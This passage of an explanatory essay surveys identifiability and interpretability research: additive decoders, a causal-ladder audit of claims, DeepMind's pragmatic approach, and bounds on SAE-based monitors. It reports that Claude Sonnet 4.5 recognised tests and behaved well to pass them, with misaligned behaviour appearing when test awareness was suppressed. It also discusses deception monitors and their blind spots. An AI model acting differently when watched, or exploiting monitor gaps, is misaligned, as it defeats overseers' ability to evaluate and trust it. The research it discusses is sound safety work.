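The additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half, but the ordinary one could not. When the team used a disconnected set of training positions, the additive decoder's score fell, as expected from the theory, so the theorem's assumption of connectedness mattered in this case.

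Both decoders reconstructed familiar images with very little error, so they would have scored about equally on a test of such images. However, a tester who had held out the images with both balls high would have found the difference without a theorem. The theorem is useful because it covers every new combination of familiar positions, including those nobody tests.

It does not cover new values, such as a ball higher than any in training. Additivity also fails when one ball hides part of another, so the team removed such images from the dataset in which balls move in two directions. Additive decoders can handle some of the aquarium scenes that violate the assumptions of Brady and colleagues, such as those where a reflection adds its light to whatever is behind the glass. But many object-centred models use masks to decide which object each pixel shows, and these masks are not additive.

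Lachapelle and colleagues point out that separating the concepts is not enough to guarantee correct new combinations. Two decoders with the same separate coordinates can produce identical training images and still produce different images elsewhere. The guarantee extends to new combinations only because the decoder is restricted, so most of the identifiability theorems discussed earlier do not provide it.

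### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state exactly what their experiments support. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

- *Association*: do certain activations predict refusal?
- *Intervention*: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- *Counterfactual*: for a particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, would a different activation have made it refuse?

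Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher rung. For example, if replacing the activations in part of a network changes its behaviour, this does not show that the part is necessary, because another part might produce the same behaviour.

Even evidence from the right rung of the causal ladder may leave several answers possible. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value under all the hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. They call for papers to state the quantity, the interventions and the set of remaining hypotheses.

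A pilot audit examined how well 186 claims in 50 papers about the internals of models matched their evidence. It assigned a rung on the causal ladder to each method and to the wording of each claim. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method for 53.5 per cent of the claims, including 12.4 per cent where it was two rungs higher.

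These figures are fragile. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications with human oversight, and seven language models then repeated them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the seven was 0.66 on the methods' rungs and 0.56 on the claims' rungs, the second of which missed the target of 0.6. Agreement on their confidence was only 0.11, so the original model's lower confidence about larger gaps is weak evidence that those claims are harder to classify.

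The audit also ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Coding conventional phrases more leniently lowers the share of claims with a gap to 47 per cent, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the true figure is between 47 and 54. This range is too narrow, because Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 41.9 per cent of the claims when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as counterfactual in the audit but as association in the checklist for other researchers.

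The audit therefore gives reasonable evidence that strong wording is common, but not that the findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues warn against drawing that second conclusion and mention a strongly worded paper whose results several groups had replicated.

### The case for judging methods by results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how the internal parts of networks produce behaviour, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. A proxy is good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal. The team also advises trying simple methods, such as prompting and probing, before inventing new ones.

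Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, before its release. On existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The edit revealed a serious problem with the tests without any proof that the vector was unique.

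The team's experience with SAEs supports the same approach. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. They now think they would have progressed faster with proxy tasks, because it was unclear what a lower but non-zero error meant for an SAE's usefulness. They had expected probes on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but in tests they mostly did not.

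The weaknesses of existing theorems strengthen the case for empirical testing. A team that must audit a model before its release has no time to wait for a better theorem, but it can test whether editing the model exposes hidden behaviour.

The team does not claim that more ambitious work is useless. A commenter on their post objected that planning research around foreseeable benefits discourages basic science, pointing out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Neither argument establishes how much a proof about concepts would help.

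### When is a proxy informative?

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if we can rule out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They consider this requirement itself a form of identifiability.

In the test-awareness example, the steering vector might also contain some of the model's general concern for ethics. Subtracting it could then cause misaligned behaviour that would not occur in ordinary use. This would explain a rise from 0 to 8 per cent just as well as the edit uncovering existing behaviour. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would show whether any large edit has this effect, but it would not rule out that the steering vector mixes test awareness with ethical concern.

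A pragmatist can answer that another experiment might show whether the vector contains more than test awareness. Researchers could subtract the vector in situations that the model already treats as real. If misaligned behaviour increased there too, the vector would probably contain something else as well. Researchers would need experiments even if they had a theorem, since only experiments can reveal that an assumption is false.

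The pragmatist can also say that the vector need not be unique. If ten different vectors pass all the tests and all lead to the right answer about the model's behaviour, researchers can use any of them. This fits Joshi and colleagues' definition of identifiability, because the answer is the same under all ten. Their reply therefore shows that a proxy must exclude the rival explanations that matter, but it does not show that researchers need a theorem to exclude them. Joshi and colleagues also accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses reliability.

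Testing becomes less reliable when researchers optimise the proxy it measures. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the pragmatic approach, warns that the more they do this, the more likely the proxy is to drift away from the goal. Holding back some tests and replacing old ones would reduce this risk.

Empirical testing is also hard to apply to situations that nobody can reproduce. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models, but some of the most important questions are about later models. Applying a result to a later model requires an assumption about what stays the same. A theorem makes that assumption explicit, which helps people look for violations, but it doesn't ensure that the assumption holds.

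### Are the recovered factors the right ones?

Even a perfectly recovered factor may not match what a person means by the concept, so Marconato and colleagues define the problem as learning a representation that lets a machine communicate with a specific person. They point out that concept labels usually come from existing collections, whose annotators may have used a word differently from the person receiving the explanation.

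The mismatch can go beyond vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues consider people whose concepts can change separately, form separate groups, or affect one another in any way. An aquarium keeper's concept "healthy", for example, might depend on the species, the colour of the shell and how the animal swims. No single recovered factor would match that concept, even if the method had recovered every factor correctly.

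A guarantee that every run recovers the same separate factors would still make the translation easier. The keeper could show once how "healthy" depends on those factors, instead of someone having to learn a new translation each time a run blends them differently. But the translation requires information from the keeper, because the photographs alone do not show how she uses the word.

The deeper objection is that there may be no single set of true hidden variables to recover. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, start from actions and the data that follow each action. They ask whether a causal model can describe some representation of those data, without assuming that a causal model produced them. The answer depends on which actions count as interventions on which variables.

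Suppose a researcher believes that depth affects light but light does not affect depth. Setting the light with a lamp should then leave the turtles' depths unchanged. But in the experiment, the turtles swim up towards the lamp. The researcher could accept that the theory is wrong, or say that the lamp was not an intervention on light alone because it also changed the depth.

If the researcher may always give the second answer, no result can count against the theory. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results fit the model's own definition, every causal model that fits the original data passes every experiment. They also show that several natural requirements for linking actions to interventions cannot all hold without this circularity. They define five alternatives that avoid it, so experiments can still refute causal models once researchers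 state which actions count as interventions.

This matters for theorems that rely on interventions. In the light tunnel, the experimenters knew which input each control changed. In a language model, experimenters know exactly which vector they add to the activations, but they only assume that adding it intervenes on "refusal". A theorem that relies on this assumption cannot also provide evidence for it.

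One response is to stop asking for the true variables and ask what all the equally good solutions have in common. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues did this when they studied which linear properties all language models with the same probabilities share. The rotated concepts give a simpler example. If shell size and light are independent Gaussians and the mixing is linear, the models that fit the photographs disagree about the shell size, but they all give the same value for

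z₁² + z₂².

We can therefore measure how unusual a photograph is overall without knowing which coordinates are correct.

Joshi and colleagues take a related view of language models. They compare a hidden concept to the magnetism of an iron filing, which we can detect with a magnet but not by looking at the filing or weighing it. What we can learn depends on the interactions available to us. This approach avoids claims about a unique truth, but the shared properties may not be the ones we need. For example, knowing how unusual the photograph is does little to help someone who wants to edit the shell.

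### What a guarantee could contribute to oversight

Suppose a developer wants to monitor a language model for deception. An element-wise guarantee could ensure that separate training runs learn the same feature, and that the feature does not also represent formality or caution. The developer could then reuse a monitor after retraining the SAE, and would know what kinds of data the monitor depends on.

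The guarantee would not show that the model uses this feature when it deceives someone. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a feature can be uniquely identifiable without affecting the model's behaviour. Testing whether it does requires interventions on the model. The guarantee would also not show that the monitor detects every kind of deception, because some of the relevant information may be outside the features the developer examines.

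*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to address this last problem. The goal is to prove that the details left out of an explanation cannot change a chosen behaviour by more than a small amount ε.

A monitor that computes a weighted sum of the activations shows what such a bound involves. An SAE splits the activations a into a part that it explains and a remainder r:

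a = Dz + r.

If the monitor's output is w · a, leaving out the remainder changes the output by at most ‖w‖ · ‖r‖. For the most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the remainder was typically about 38 per cent as long as the activation. With weights and activations of length 1, the monitor's output could be wrong by as much as about 0.38. That would be too large if the difference between an alarm and no alarm were 0.1. It is harder to bound the response of a real model's later layers, because they are not simple weighted sums.

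This kind of guarantee is separate from identifiability. An SAE's dictionary could be unique and still leave out something dangerous, and two different dictionaries could both leave out only details with little influence.

Greenspan and colleagues hope to obtain these bounds with renormalisation, a framework from physics for describing a system at different levels of detail. A physicist might replace each block of atoms in a magnet with its average, then adjust the interaction strengths to keep predictions about the whole magnet correct. For a network, researchers would have to choose which features to combine, which behaviours to preserve and how much error to allow. The method should then return a smaller set of features, ranked by their influence, with a bound on the effect of everything else.

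Greenspan and colleagues have not yet proved such bounds. They expect to do so first in toy models, and accept that the bounds may weaken in realistic systems. The version they consider achievable is probabilistic, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to rule out rare but catastrophic behaviour. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which seem to fade as the description becomes coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour.
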